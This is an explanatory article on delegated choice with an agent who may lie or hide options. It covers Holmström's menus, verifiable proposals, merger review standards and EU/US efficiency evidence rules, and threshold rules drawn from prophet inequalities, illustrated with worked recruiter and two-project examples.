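# Delegating a Choice to an Agent Who May Lie: Verifiable Proposals, Partial Evidence and Costly Checks

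## How delegation works and where lying enters

In economics and computer science, delegation means leaving a choice to someone who knows the options better but has different interests. For example, a chief executive lets a manager choose among investment projects, and a competition authority waits for two companies to propose the merger they want. The economist Bengt Holmström first formalized the problem in his doctoral thesis in the late 1970s, and computer scientists have since studied it too. How well the delegating party can do depends largely on which false claims the better-informed party could make without being caught, and on how much it would cost to expose the others.

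### An owner and her recruiter

The owner of a small firm needs an accountant and leaves the search to a recruiter. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) uses a larger version of this case as its running example, in which a firm hands its hiring to an outside agency. The owner is the principal, who delegates the choice and sets the rules. The recruiter is the agent, who has the information and makes the proposal. Each candidate is worth x to the owner and y to the recruiter. These values can differ widely because, for example, the recruiter may owe one candidate a favour or want to keep another free for a better client. The recruiter's type is everything he knows that the owner does not, including every candidate's x and y and the documents in his files.

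A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns what the agent says and shows into a decision. One example is "hire whomever the agent recommends". A stricter one is "hire the person the agent recommends if that person has a professional qualification, and otherwise leave the post empty". Under the stricter rule, the qualified candidates form the eligible set, the proposals the owner has promised to accept.

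The promise has to bind her. Suppose she has announced that she will turn down unqualified people, hoping to push the recruiter towards better ones, and he proposes a capable candidate who lacks the qualification. She would now rather hire that person than leave the job unfilled. If the recruiter foresees that she will give in, her announcement has no effect on whom he proposes. The theory therefore usually assumes commitment, meaning that the principal can hold to the announced rule even when she would benefit from breaking it.

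Models of delegation usually assume that the owner may pay the recruiter a fixed fee but cannot vary his pay with the person he proposes. Many real cases fit this assumption. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) note in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* that regulators can often accept or reject a company's proposal but cannot pay the company more for a better one. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, add the example of financial advisers whose contracts do not tie their income to the client's returns. Even an employer who could pay by result may have reason not to. Agents typically have several tasks, and Armstrong and Vickers (2008) point out in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* that rewarding one can draw effort away from others that nobody measures. Without such payments, the owner can influence the recruiter only through her choice of which proposals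 to accept.

### Four lies

The recruiter can mislead the owner in four ways. He can exaggerate a candidate's ability, presenting a mediocre bookkeeper as an excellent one. He can propose someone who does not exist, or someone he never met who would not take the job. He can hide a better candidate, either by leaving her out or by sending only the weak half of her file. And he can claim a search he never made, reporting twenty interviews after holding three.

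Evidence about the proposal can rule out overstatement and invention. Bechtel and Dughmi assume that a proposal comes with "an easy to verify proof" of its value, such as an applicant's CV or a detailed analysis of a merger. If the agent misstates an option's value or proposes one he never examined, the principal notices and both parties end up with nothing, so the agent gains from neither lie. Kleinberg and Kleinberg get the same protection in another way. If the agent proposes an option he never found, the principal cannot adopt it, the status quo continues, and the agent suffers a penalty. The evidence need not show how an option will turn out. Armstrong and Vickers require only that both parties know the same things about the project when the choice is made. A new accountant may still disappoint, for example, so x is her expected value given everything in the file.

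Documents about the proposed candidate provide no evidence about the other two lies. The owner may have perfect evidence that this candidate is good and still not know that the recruiter turned away someone better after the first interview. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the principal sees only the solution that the agent presents, not the others he considered. The owner therefore has to rely on incentives to discourage hiding. If she rules out in advance the kind of candidate the recruiter would rather promote, he has less reason to hide the better one.

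The size of the search is harder to monitor. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the principal and agent agree on the number of options the agent will examine. Their main rule for the principal does not use the agent's own values y, but it does depend on that number. For example, a standard that suits the best of twenty candidates will leave the post empty too often if the recruiter saw only three. Armstrong and Vickers relax the assumption a little. In their basic model, the principal knows only how likely each number of projects is, and the agent has no influence over the number.

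### When the agent can say anything

When there is no evidence, the recruiter can make any claim. The owner could use many kinds of rules, including questionnaires, rankings and rounds of negotiation, but needs to consider only truthful mechanisms, in which the agent just reports his type and honest reporting is his best choice. This follows from the revelation principle, the theorem that any outcome achievable by some mechanism is also achievable by a truthful one. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, several economists, including Holmström, extended it independently later in the decade, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

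The proof starts with any mechanism and lets m(t) be the message that an agent of type t finds it best to send. A second mechanism asks only for the agent's type and responds to each report t′ with the decision that m(t′) would have produced in the first. An agent of type t who falsely reports t′ gets the outcome of m(t′). He could have got that outcome in the first mechanism by sending m(t′), but he found it best to send m(t). Lying therefore gains him nothing, and his honest report leads to the same decision as before.

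One step in this argument requires that an agent of type t could have sent m(t′). Ball and Kattwinkel (2019) identify this as an implicit assumption of the standard theory, in which each type can freely mimic every other. A recruiter with no qualified candidate can say that he has one, but he cannot attach her certificate. Once messages include such evidence, the principle can fail. Strausz (2017) shows in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* that this depends on whether one counts the evidence as part of the outcome.

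Even where the theorem holds, truthfulness may not be worth much to the principal. A rule of always hiring the first name on the list is truthful, because the recruiter has nothing to gain by lying, but it ignores what he reports. When an agent can say anything, a truthful rule cannot respond much to what he knows.

*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) gives the argument in its simplest form. Suppose the owner asks the recruiter to score every candidate and fixes a rule that converts the scores into a hire. Let S be the set of candidates who would win under some set of scores. The recruiter knows the rule, so he finds his favourite in S and submits scores that select that person. The owner learns only which candidate in S he prefers, so any rule she could devise has the same result as giving him a list and letting him choose from it.

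This is Holmström's delegation problem. In his version, as Armstrong and Vickers set it out, the decision is a number d, and the agent privately observes a state of the world θ that affects both parties' payoffs. The principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent takes the one he likes best. She could instead commit to a decision rule d(θ) and ask him to announce θ. But she never observes θ, so he can get any decision in the rule's range by choosing what to announce. The two procedures therefore give the same results, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) uses this equivalence to reduce the principal's contracting problem to choosing a menu of permitted decisions.

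The equivalence applies to rules that don't involve chance. A principal who randomises offers a menu of lotteries, and sometimes does better. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who does not know how likely the different states are. When the agent always wants a higher action than she does, her best mechanism can attach more randomness to higher reports. Both parties dislike the randomness, so it works somewhat like a fine that the agent pays but the principal doesn't receive, and it lets her keep the average action below what the agent would choose.

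### What a menu is worth

A menu can still be valuable. Suppose the recruiter also sets the accountant's starting salary. He knows the going rate, while the owner knows only that, on some scale, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants to pay exactly the going rate, but he wants to offer 1/4 more so that candidates accept quickly. Her loss is the square of the gap between the salary and the going rate.

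If she ignores him and always offers 1/2, her average loss is 1/12. If she lets him choose freely, he always offers 1/4 too much and her average loss is 1/16. Capping his offer at 3/4 lowers her average loss to 1/24, half of what she would lose without him. When the going rate is below 1/2, he still offers 1/4 too much, which contributes 1/32 to the average. When the rate is above 1/2, he offers 3/4, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and this contributes the remaining 1/96.

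If the recruiter wants to pay b more than she does, with b no greater than 1/2, her best ceiling is 1 − b. A recruiter who shares her preferences exactly needs no ceiling. At b = 1/2 the ceiling drops to 1/2, he always offers it, and his knowledge is of no use to her. The ally principle says that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to her own. Holmström established it for menus that consist of a single interval, like the salaries up to a ceiling. Armstrong and Vickers report a finding by Alonso and Matouschek that when the best menu is not a single interval, it can be best to give less discretion to an agent with closer preferences.

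The ceiling works because the recruiter and the owner both want a higher salary when the going rate is higher, so the owner gains by letting the recruiter respond to that rate. If the agent's wishes are unrelated to the principal's, the principal gains nothing by offering a menu, and she needs some way to check what the agent says.

### Free, partial and costly verification

With free verification, the principal learns the true value of whatever the agent proposes. Armstrong and Vickers use mergers as their example. They assume that once two companies propose a deal, the competition authority can verify how it would affect profits and consumers, but cannot see the deals the companies passed over.

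Partial verification rules out some lies but not others. Goel and Hann-Caruthers describe a technology firm that wants a good programmer but whose hiring committee favors social skills. If the firm requires a certificate for every claim about coding ability, the committee can make a strong programmer look weaker by leaving out a certificate, but it cannot forge one. Evidence that an agent can hide but not forge is the most common form of partial verification.

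Under costly verification, the principal can learn the truth by paying for a check. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by choices such as a government policy, where establishing an option's true value may be expensive. Each option in the model has its own inspection cost, and the principal decides what to inspect after hearing from the agent. If inspection costs enough, she does better to pick an option without inspecting it.

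Hajiaghayi and colleagues suggest that a principal might reasonably trust an agent's figures without checking them, because she may discover a lie once she has carried out the proposal, or because a lie may damage the agent's reputation. Both reasons are weaker in a one-off dealing. A recruiter who hopes for the owner's business next year has more reason to be careful about his claims than a recruiter on his last job.

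### Two projects

We can compare these forms of checking on a common scale using a small example. The agent sees two projects. Each has a value x to the principal and a value y to the agent, and all four values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal can take one project or neither, and taking neither is worth zero to both parties.

Suppose first that the principal sees everything the agent sees, so she takes the project with the higher x. The higher value is below a number t when both values are, which happens with probability t². Its average is therefore 1 − ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. This is the full-information benchmark. It corresponds to Kleinberg and Kleinberg's benchmark of a principal who could search for herself and keep the best option she found.

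Now suppose that she can check nothing. By the menu argument, her only decision is which projects to leave open to the agent. If she permits just one, she gets its average value, 1/2. If she permits both, the agent takes the project with the higher y. Because y is independent of x, the average x of that project is also 1/2. Questionnaires and lotteries cannot help, because the agent's best response to them depends only on the two values of y. The principal therefore gets 1/2 whatever she offers, and being able to commit does not help her.

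The result depends on x and y being independent. If the agent valued each project as the principal does (y = x), she could let him choose freely and receive the full 2/3 on average. If his interests were opposed to hers (y = 1 − x), he would always choose the project that is worse for her, giving her an average of 1/3. She would do better to name one project herself and get 1/2 on average.

It also matters that the two projects look alike beforehand. If the principal knew that one was better on average, she could exclude the other from the menu. Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise work by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart on principals who cannot check a proposal's values and can only allow or exclude options based on prior knowledge. Such a principal cannot guarantee herself any fixed share of the full-information benchmark. Finding her best menu is computationally intractable in general,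 but a simple method secures a third of what that menu would give. In the two-project example, her prior knowledge doesn't favour either project, so any improvement on 1/2 has to come from verification, which can add at most 1/6, for a total of 2/3.

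## A competition authority deciding which mergers to allow

Armstrong and Vickers developed their model, in which the authority does not see the deals that companies passed over, to address a dispute over which test a competition authority should apply to mergers. Under a total-welfare standard, the authority adds the companies' extra profit to consumers' gain or loss and allows the merger if the sum is positive. Under a consumer-welfare standard, it blocks any merger that harms consumers. Many economists prefer the total-welfare standard, while most jurisdictions look mainly at the effect on consumers. An authority that cares about total welfare can still have a reason to apply the consumer test, because the companies choose which merger to propose.

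### How a stricter test can bring a better merger

Suppose a firm could make either of two mergers, but not both. Merger A would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. Merger B would raise profits by 7 and give consumers 2, for a total gain of 9. Under a total-welfare standard both would pass, so the firm proposes A, which earns it more. Under a consumer-welfare standard A would fail, so the firm proposes B, and the total gain is 9 instead of 6. An authority that wants to maximize total welfare therefore does better here by announcing a consumer-welfare standard.

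Armstrong and Vickers call this a selection effect, in which the authority sees only the mergers that firms have picked from a larger pool. They quote the economists Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz, who picture each merger on a map where profit increases to the east and consumer gains increase to the north. Because firms always push east, Farrell and Katz write, "there is something to be said for someone adding a northerly force".

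When B doesn't exist, the firm proposes nothing under the stricter test, and society loses the 6 that A would have brought. If A is always available and B is available with probability q, the total-welfare standard yields 6 every time and the consumer standard yields 9q on average, so the consumer standard is better when q is above 2/3. In some industries, mergers between competitors save only fixed costs, such as a second head office, so prices don't fall and consumers can only lose. A consumer standard would block every such merger, including those that raise total welfare.

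Selection also makes approval rates hard to interpret. The European Commission has approved more than 99% of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). A strict rule could also produce a rate this high, because companies that know the rule have little reason to propose a merger that would be blocked.

### The shape of the best rule

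Choosing between two standards is a special case of finding the best eligible set of any kind. In Armstrong and Vickers' model, each project has a payoff y to the agent, such as the merging firms' profit, and a value x that matters to the principal directly, such as the gain to consumers. The principal's payoff is x + αy, where α is the weight she puts on the agent's interests. This weight is 0 for an authority that cares only about consumers and 1 for one that maximizes total welfare. The agent has a random number of projects, each drawn independently from a distribution the principal knows, and he proposes the eligible one with the highest y.

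The best eligible set always has the form x ≥ r(y), where the threshold r(y) can vary with the agent's gain y. The agent is indifferent among projects that give him the same y, so his behaviour depends only on what share of them the principal accepts, not on which ones. Whatever share she chooses, she does best to accept the projects with the highest x, which gives a threshold at each y.

A principal who ignored the selection effect would accept every project she prefers to nothing, meaning every project with x + αy ≥ 0. Armstrong and Vickers call this the naive rule, and it is best only if the agent never has more than one project. Otherwise she should reject some projects that would benefit her. Suppose she raises the naive rule's threshold slightly at some level of y. The projects she now rejects were worth almost nothing to her, so she loses almost nothing when the agent has no alternative.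 When he does have one, he proposes an eligible project with a lower y, whose average value to her is clearly positive. A small enough increase from the naive threshold therefore always raises her expected payoff.

She should tighten the threshold until a project exactly on it is worth as much to her as she would expect to get by rejecting it and having the agent move on to his next-best eligible project, if he has one. A project with y = 0 has no lower-y alternative to push him towards, so r(0) = 0. The higher y is, the more alternatives the project would displace, and the further the best threshold rises above the naive one.

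The model also justifies the consumer-welfare standard under specific conditions. Let y be uniform between 0 and 1 and x uniform between −1 and 1, and let the number of possible mergers follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. If the authority maximizes total welfare and firms have four possible mergers on average, its best threshold is zero at every level of profit, which is the consumer-welfare standard. If the average is below four, the threshold slopes down, so the authority tolerates some harm to consumers when profits are high enough. If the average is above four, the threshold slopes up, so the most profitable mergers must benefit consumers the most to be approved. The choice between the two standards therefore depends partly on how many options firms typically have, which the authority can't observe.

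### The two projects with free verification

In the two-project example the principal cares only about x, so α = 0. Every project is worth something to her, so the naive rule accepts them all. The agent then picks the project with the higher y, and the principal gets 1/2 on average, the same as when she could verify nothing. Seeing the proposed project's values helps her only if she uses them to reject some proposals.

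To find her best threshold, let s(y) be the probability that a project gives the agent less than y or fails the threshold. A project with agent value y passes with probability 1 − r(y), so s′(y) = 1 − r(y), and s(1) = 1.

Now take a project exactly on the threshold at y. Whether she accepts it matters only if the agent would propose it, which requires the other project to give him less than y or to be ineligible. That has probability s(y), and accepting then brings her r(y). If she rejects it, he proposes the other project, provided that one is eligible. A project with agent value z is eligible with probability 1 − r(z) and is then worth (1 + r(z))/2 to her on average. Multiplying these and adding up over all z below y gives the condition for indifference:

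r(y)·s(y) = ∫₀ʸ ½(1 − r(z)²) dz

Differentiating both sides and using s′ = 1 − r gives r′·s = ½(1 − r)², so (1 − r)·√s is constant in y. Call the constant a. Since r(0) = 0, s(0) = a². Integrating s′·√s = a from y = 0 to y = 1 gives ⅔(1 − a³) = a, or 2a³ + 3a − 2 = 0, so a ≈ 0.554.

The threshold is therefore 0 at y = 0 and 1 − a ≈ 0.446 at y = 1. It rises quickly at first, to about 0.23 at y = 0.25 and 0.34 at y = 0.5. The probability that both projects give the agent less than y or are ineligible is s(y)², so her average payoff is

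∫ ½(1 + r) d(s²) = 1 − 2a/3 − a⁴/3 ≈ 0.600

Free verification of the proposal thus closes about three fifths of the gap between 1/2 and the full-information benchmark of 2/3. To do this, she must rule out about 31% of all projects, even though each would be better for her than nothing. About 9% of the time, both of the agent's projects are ineligible and she gets neither. A single fixed threshold on x does nearly as well here, and researchers have proved general guarantees for such simple rules.

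The figure of 0.600 does not depend on y being uniform. Armstrong and Vickers show that when α = 0 and x and y are independent, the principal's payoff is the same for any continuous distribution of y, because the agent's choice depends only on how he ranks the projects. But if projects that are good for the agent also tend to be good for the principal, she should accept a larger share of them.

### Asking for a list, using chance, and keeping the promise

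If the principal can verify only the project she finally carries out, she gains nothing by asking the agent to list all his projects and then choosing from the list. He can invent the other entries, so he is again choosing from a menu. If she can check every project on the list and knows that he has exactly two, she can demand both and take the better one, which gives her the full 2/3. Armstrong and Vickers consider it implausible that she would know the number. If she doesn't, an agent with two projects can claim to have only one. A firm that must show two mergers could also construct an artificial second one, slightly worse for everybody.

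The principal can sometimes do better by accepting some projects at random. Suppose the agent has two projects, each equally likely to be good or poor. A good project is worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent, and a poor one is worth 0.1 to her and 0.9 to him. Her best eligible set contains only good projects and gives her 0.75 on average. If she also accepts a poor project half of the time, an agent with one of each still proposes the good one, because he prefers a certain 0.5 to a 50% chance of 0.9. When both projects are poor, she now sometimes gets 0.1 instead of nothing, which raises her average to 0.7625. This works only if a rejected agent can't return with his other project, and Armstrong and Vickers doubt that a principal could commit to such a rule in practice.

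Even a simple threshold depends on commitment, since an authority that blocks merger A and then hears that B was never possible would gain 6 by allowing A after all. In *Internal versus External Growth in Industries with Scale Economies*, Mermelstein, Nocke and colleagues (2020) use a computational model in which firms can grow by investing or merging. They find that an authority able to commit to a policy can achieve significantly higher welfare than one that decides each case as it comes.

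### When the agent has to look for projects

So far the agent has had his projects from the start. If he must spend effort to find them, a strict rule can discourage him from looking, so the principal may want to accept projects that are bad for her.

Armstrong and Vickers show that in this case the best threshold is linear in y, whatever the distribution of projects. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, y is uniform between 0 and 1, α = 0, delay has no cost, and each new project costs the agent 0.3 to find. If the principal accepts only projects with x ≥ 0, half of those he finds are eligible, and they give him 1/2 on average. Each search is worth 0.25 to him, which is less than the search cost, so he never searches and she gets nothing. Her best rule accepts a project if x is at least about 0.44 − 0.96y, and gives her an average payoff of about 0.44. Under this rule she accepts a project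 that gives her −0.5 if it gives the agent nearly 1. With a flat threshold, she would have to accept projects with x as low as −0.2 to get him to search, and her average payoff would be 0.4.

The line slopes down because projects with a high y give the agent the most reason to search, so the principal gives up less by being lenient there. If the agent already has his projects, she should be stricter when y is high, because a high y draws him away from the projects she would prefer. Whether a competition authority should be stricter or more lenient toward mergers with a high y therefore depends on whether firms usually have several possible deals available or must spend heavily to find one. When the search cost is low, the threshold is high for every y. At a cost of 0.01 per project, the principal accepts only projects with x of about 0.95 or more.

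### A tougher test for larger mergers

A rule that varies with profit requires the authority to know the firms' gain. Nocke and Whinston (2013), in *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, derive a similar rule based on market shares, which are easier to observe. In their model, an authority wants to maximize expected consumer surplus, and firms choose which of several mutually exclusive mergers to propose. They find that the authority should apply a tougher standard to mergers involving firms with a larger market share before the merger. This is because firms always propose the larger merger when it is better for consumers, but sometimes also propose it when a smaller one would be better.

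In Nocke and Whinston's 2011 working paper, the authority measures a merger's size by how much it raises the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in the market. It calculates the rise naively, by assuming that the merged firm's share will equal the sum of the merging firms' existing shares. If a firm with 10% of the market merges with one that has 20%, the index rises by 30² − 10² − 20² = 400. If it merges with a firm that has 30%, the rise is 600. The authority should require a larger apparent gain to consumers from the second merger, so a merger that looks mildly good for consumers might pass if it is small and fail if it is large.

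When the authority is not choosing between alternative mergers, a simpler policy can be right. Nocke and Whinston (2010), in *Dynamic Merger Review*, study mergers that firms propose over time, where approving one can change the effects of later ones. They identify conditions under which the authority can ignore the future and approve any merger that does not lower consumer surplus in the current market.

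### What authorities accept as evidence

These models assume that the authority can verify what a proposed merger will do. In practice, it can estimate the harm from lost competition partly through its own investigation, but to estimate the benefits, which competition lawyers call efficiencies, it needs plans and cost data held by the companies. A firm that expects the authority to object has an incentive to overstate efficiencies, so authorities have set out in writing which claims they will accept.

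The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued the current US merger guidelines in December 2023. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that a lawyer at the commission said in January 2026 that the agency was relying on them to assess deals involving artificial intelligence. The guidelines (US Department of Justice) give no credit to vague or speculative claims about a merger's benefits. The merging parties must present evidence that the benefits are verifiable and that they could not achieve them without this merger. The agencies consider other ways to achieve the same benefits, including internal growth, a contract between the companies, or a merger with another company.

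The European Union's rules are changing. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the Assessment of Horizontal Mergers* (2004), a claimed efficiency must benefit consumers, be specific to the merger and be verifiable. The Commission must be reasonably certain that the gains will materialize and be large enough to counteract the merger's harm. It asks the companies to quantify the gains where reasonably possible, and gives less weight to those further in the future. The companies carry the burden of proof because they hold most of the relevant information. The Commission looks for evidence such as internal documents that managers used in deciding on the merger, statements to shareholders, past examples of similar gains, and outside experts' studies from before the merger. Much of this material dates from a time when the companies had their own reasons to get the numbers right, and it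 would be harder for them to adapt it to the regulator's questions afterwards.

A claim without evidence therefore counts for nothing under either set of rules. This is sensible because if the authority gave even partial credit for unsupported claims, every firm would make them. But it penalizes firms with real benefits that they can't prove. Suppose a merger would cost consumers 3 through weaker competition and save them 5 through lower production costs. If the firms can document only 2 of the 5, the authority counts the merger as a loss of 1 and blocks it, although consumers would have gained 2. The firms pay to assemble most of the proof, which saves the authority part of the expense of checking.

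The condition that gains be specific to the merger is directly relevant to the hidden merger B. Under the 2004 guidelines, the companies must show that no realistic and less anti-competitive alternative, such as a licence or a differently structured merger, would preserve the gains. They must therefore give evidence about options they didn't propose, which Armstrong and Vickers assume the principal can't get. Such evidence is also hard to supply, because a firm can more easily document the deal it made than show that no other deal was possible. The Commission considers only alternatives that are reasonably practical for the companies concerned.

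But this condition applies only when companies rely on efficiencies to offset a harm. The Commission's benchmark is that consumers should be no worse off. A merger that brings 10 in profit and 1 to consumers meets it, even if the same firm could have proposed one that brought 7 in profit and 5 to consumers. This is the naive rule for an authority that cares only about consumers, and in both models it is too lenient when firms can choose which merger to propose. The closest thing in the 2004 guidelines to a stricter test for larger mergers is that the Commission must be more certain of the benefits when the possible harm to competition is greater. That raises the standard of proof, whereas Nocke and Whinston would require a larger gain for consumers even with perfect proof.

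According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*, the European Commission has never formally approved a merger because its efficiencies outweighed a significant harm to competition. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2026) observes that merger filings often mention benefits but that relatively few companies have presented significant evidence for them. The two facts may reinforce each other, since firms have little reason to pay for a kind of evidence that has never been the formal basis for an approval.

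The Commission announced new guidelines on December 7, 2026, for mergers notified after January 1, 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they contain detailed guidance on efficiencies, including gains from innovation and investment that take longer to appear. Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* notes that the April 2026 draft kept the three conditions of 2004. The draft also aligned the standard of proof for a merger's benefits with the one the Commission must meet to show harm.

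## An expert who searches and proposes one option that can be checked for free

Armstrong and Vickers look for the principal's best rule, which depends on how many projects the agent tends to have and how their values vary. Kleinberg and Kleinberg ask how much a principal can lose by delegating instead of searching herself. They show that a simple rule always secures at least half of the full-information benchmark, even if the agent wants the opposite of what she wants.

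### The search and the proposal

In their main model, the agent draws n options independently from a distribution that both parties know. Both x and y are nonnegative and may be related in any way. The agent proposes one option, and if it falls outside the eligible set, both parties get zero.

The result depends on two assumptions from the opening section, that the agent cannot misstate the x of the option he proposes and that the principal cannot adopt an option he never found. All of the principal's losses in this model arise because the agent can still hide options.

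### Why one proposal is enough

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the owner cannot do better with a more elaborate procedure, such as a ranking of candidates or several rounds of questions, as long as the procedure does not involve chance.

Take any procedure, and let R be the set of options she might end up adopting when the agent responds to it as well as he can. Replace it with a simpler rule, under which he proposes one option and she accepts it if it is in R. Suppose that, given what he has found, the old procedure would have ended with option A. Since A is in R, he can propose it and get it. He has three ways to deviate:

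- He can propose another option B that he found and that is in R. Some set of answers in the old procedure would have produced B, and he chose the answers that led to A, so he likes A at least as much.
- He can propose an option outside R, which she rejects, leaving him with zero.
- He can propose an option he never found, which she cannot adopt and for which he suffers a penalty.

None of these is better for him than proposing A, so the simple rule gives the same result as the old procedure.

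This argument resembles the proof of the revelation principle and has a similar weakness. It assumes that the agent could have given any answers in the old procedure, whatever he had found. This assumption fails if the principal can demand a full list and verify every entry, so the result covers only procedures in which she checks just the option she adopts.

It does not cover lotteries either, as Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) point out in *Delegated Pandora's Box*. Bechtel and Dughmi found that, in a simple setting, randomized rules sometimes do better than deterministic ones, but not in the worst case.

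### The gambler and the prophet

The proof that a simple rule secures half of the benchmark comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees independent random amounts one at a time, knowing their distributions but not the amounts still to come. After seeing each one, she either takes it and stops or gives it up for good. A prophet sees all the amounts in advance and takes the largest.

*Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) describes the classic result of Krengel, Sucheston and Garling that the gambler can always expect at least half as much as the prophet. No larger fraction holds in general. Results of this kind are called prophet inequalities. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that the gambler can get this half by fixing one threshold in advance and taking the first amount that reaches it.

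The principal's threshold determines which options are eligible, and the agent proposes his favourite among them, the one with the highest y. A gambler who saw the same options in descending order of y and stopped at the first eligible one would make the same choice. The agent's ranking therefore serves as the order of arrival, and the principal gets the gambler's choice without seeing the sequence.

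In the standard gambling problem, the order of arrival is unrelated to the amounts, but the agent's order can depend on them. If his interests are opposed to the principal's, for example, the options that are worst for her come first. This could mislead a gambler who adjusted her threshold as she went along, but the guarantee for a single fixed threshold holds for every order.

### The median threshold

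Let x\* be the highest x among the n options. The full-information benchmark is its average value, E[x\*]. The principal chooses a threshold θ that x\* is equally likely to reach or miss, and accepts any option with x ≥ θ. An option's excess is the amount by which its x exceeds θ, or zero if its x is below θ. Let S be the sum of the average excesses of all n options.

We first need an upper limit on the benchmark. The best option is worth at most θ plus its own excess, which is no more than the excesses of all the options added together. Therefore

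E[x\*] ≤ θ + S

Under the threshold rule, the agent proposes an eligible option whenever one exists, because he prefers it to nothing. With probability 1/2, at least one option reaches θ, and the principal then gets at least θ. This guaranteed θ contributes θ/2 to her average payoff.

She also gets the excess of whatever he proposes. If several options are eligible, he might propose the one with the smallest excess, so we count the excess only when exactly one option is eligible and he has no choice. For a given option, this requires all the others to be below θ. The probability of that is at least the probability that all n options are below θ, which is 1/2. Because the options are independent, it does not depend on the value of the option in question. On average she therefore receives at least half of each option's excess, or S/2 in total. Adding the two parts gives

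payoff ≥ θ/2 + S/2 ≥ ½ E[x\*]

The proof does not use y, so the principal can apply the rule without knowing the agent's preferences. The options can also come from different distributions, as when each employee in a division contributes one idea. If x takes only a few values, there may be no threshold that splits the probability exactly in half. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that she should then set θ at the median and accept either every option that reaches θ or only those that exceed it. They show that at least one of these two rules secures half.

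No deterministic rule can guarantee the owner more than half of what she would get by seeing every value herself. Suppose the recruiter has a safe candidate, who is always worth 1 to the owner, and a long shot, who is worth 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The recruiter gains a lot from placing the safe candidate and almost nothing from placing the long shot. If the owner saw both values, she would get 1.99 on average. If her rule accepts the safe candidate, the recruiter always proposes him and the owner gets 1. If it doesn't, she can get only the long shot, who is also worth 1 on average. Bechtel and Dughmi use a two-option example of this kind, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg construct one in which all the options come from the same distribution.

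### Better guarantees when x and y are unrelated

The safe candidate causes trouble because the recruiter prefers the option that is usually worse for the owner. If x and y are independent, his favourite eligible option is on average as good for her as a random eligible one. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that she can then secure 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark with a threshold on x alone. The result requires all the options to come from one distribution, in which no single value of x or y has positive probability. She sets the threshold so that the probability that no option reaches it is 1/e (about 37%) instead of 50%.

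If she can also see y, a rule that demands a higher x when y is high secures a fraction (1 − 6/n) × 0.745 under the same conditions. This formula gives no positive guarantee for six or fewer options, and it exceeds 1 − 1/e only when n is at least 40. The constant 0.745 is the best fraction a gambler can secure when all the amounts come from the same distribution.

### The two projects with a flat threshold

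In the two-project example, suppose the principal accepts any project with x ≥ t. At least one project is eligible with probability 1 − t². The agent proposes the eligible one with the higher y, and because y is independent of x, its average value to her is the midpoint between t and 1. Her payoff is therefore

(1 − t²)(1 + t)/2

The median threshold solves t² = 1/2, so t ≈ 0.707 and she gets 0.427. The threshold that secures 1 − 1/e solves t² = 1/e, so t ≈ 0.607 and she gets 0.508. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives her best threshold, t = 1/3, and a payoff of 16/27, or about 0.593.

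If the agent's interests were opposed to hers, with y = 1 − x, he would propose whichever eligible project was worse for her. With probability (1 − t)² both projects are eligible, and the worse one is worth t + (1 − t)/3 to her on average. With probability 2t(1 − t) only one is eligible, and it is worth (1 + t)/2 on average. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

| Threshold t | Chance that she gets neither project | Payoff if x and y are independent | Payoff if y = 1 − x |
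|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 11% | 0.593 | 0.543 |
| 0.414 | 17% | 0.586 | 0.552 |
| 0.607 | 37% | 0.508 | 0.498 |
| 0.707 | 50% | 0.427 | 0.423 |

The last column shows the least she can get from each threshold, whatever the relation between x and y, because the most harm an agent can do is to always propose the worst eligible project. A threshold of 0.414 maximizes this minimum and guarantees her 0.552, more than the 1/2 she could get without verification. With a high threshold, the agent's preferences hardly matter because he rarely has two eligible projects to choose between, but she often gets nothing.

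The median threshold is guaranteed to yield only half the benchmark of 2/3, or 0.333. Here it yields 0.427, and the best flat threshold yields 0.593, or 89% of the benchmark. The guarantee is low because it has to hold for every distribution, including those where most of the benchmark comes from rare and very valuable options that justify a high threshold. In this example x cannot exceed 1, so there is little to gain by holding out for a very valuable option. The proof's upper limit on the benchmark is also loose here, at 0.793 compared with the true value of 0.667.

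A principal who knows the distribution should therefore calculate her best threshold instead of using the median. Seeing y as well would barely help in this example, since the best rule from the previous section, which varies with y, gives 0.600 compared with 0.593 for the flat threshold.

### When searching costs money

So far the agent has drawn his options for free. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study a model in which both parties know a list of options and what each is worth, but not which ones are feasible. For example, there may be several standard ways to structure a merger, but only some will work for the companies involved. An option is feasible with a known probability p, and the agent pays a cost c to find out whether it is. This cost also reduces the principal's payoff, since she regards it as waste.

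The principal gives each option the score x − c/p. If an option is worth 10 to her, costs 1 to investigate and is feasible one time in five, its score is 10 − 5 = 5. She announces a threshold and accepts a feasible option if its score is at least that high. With the right threshold, she gets at least half of what she would get, after costs, from the best possible search of her own. If the agent can investigate only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

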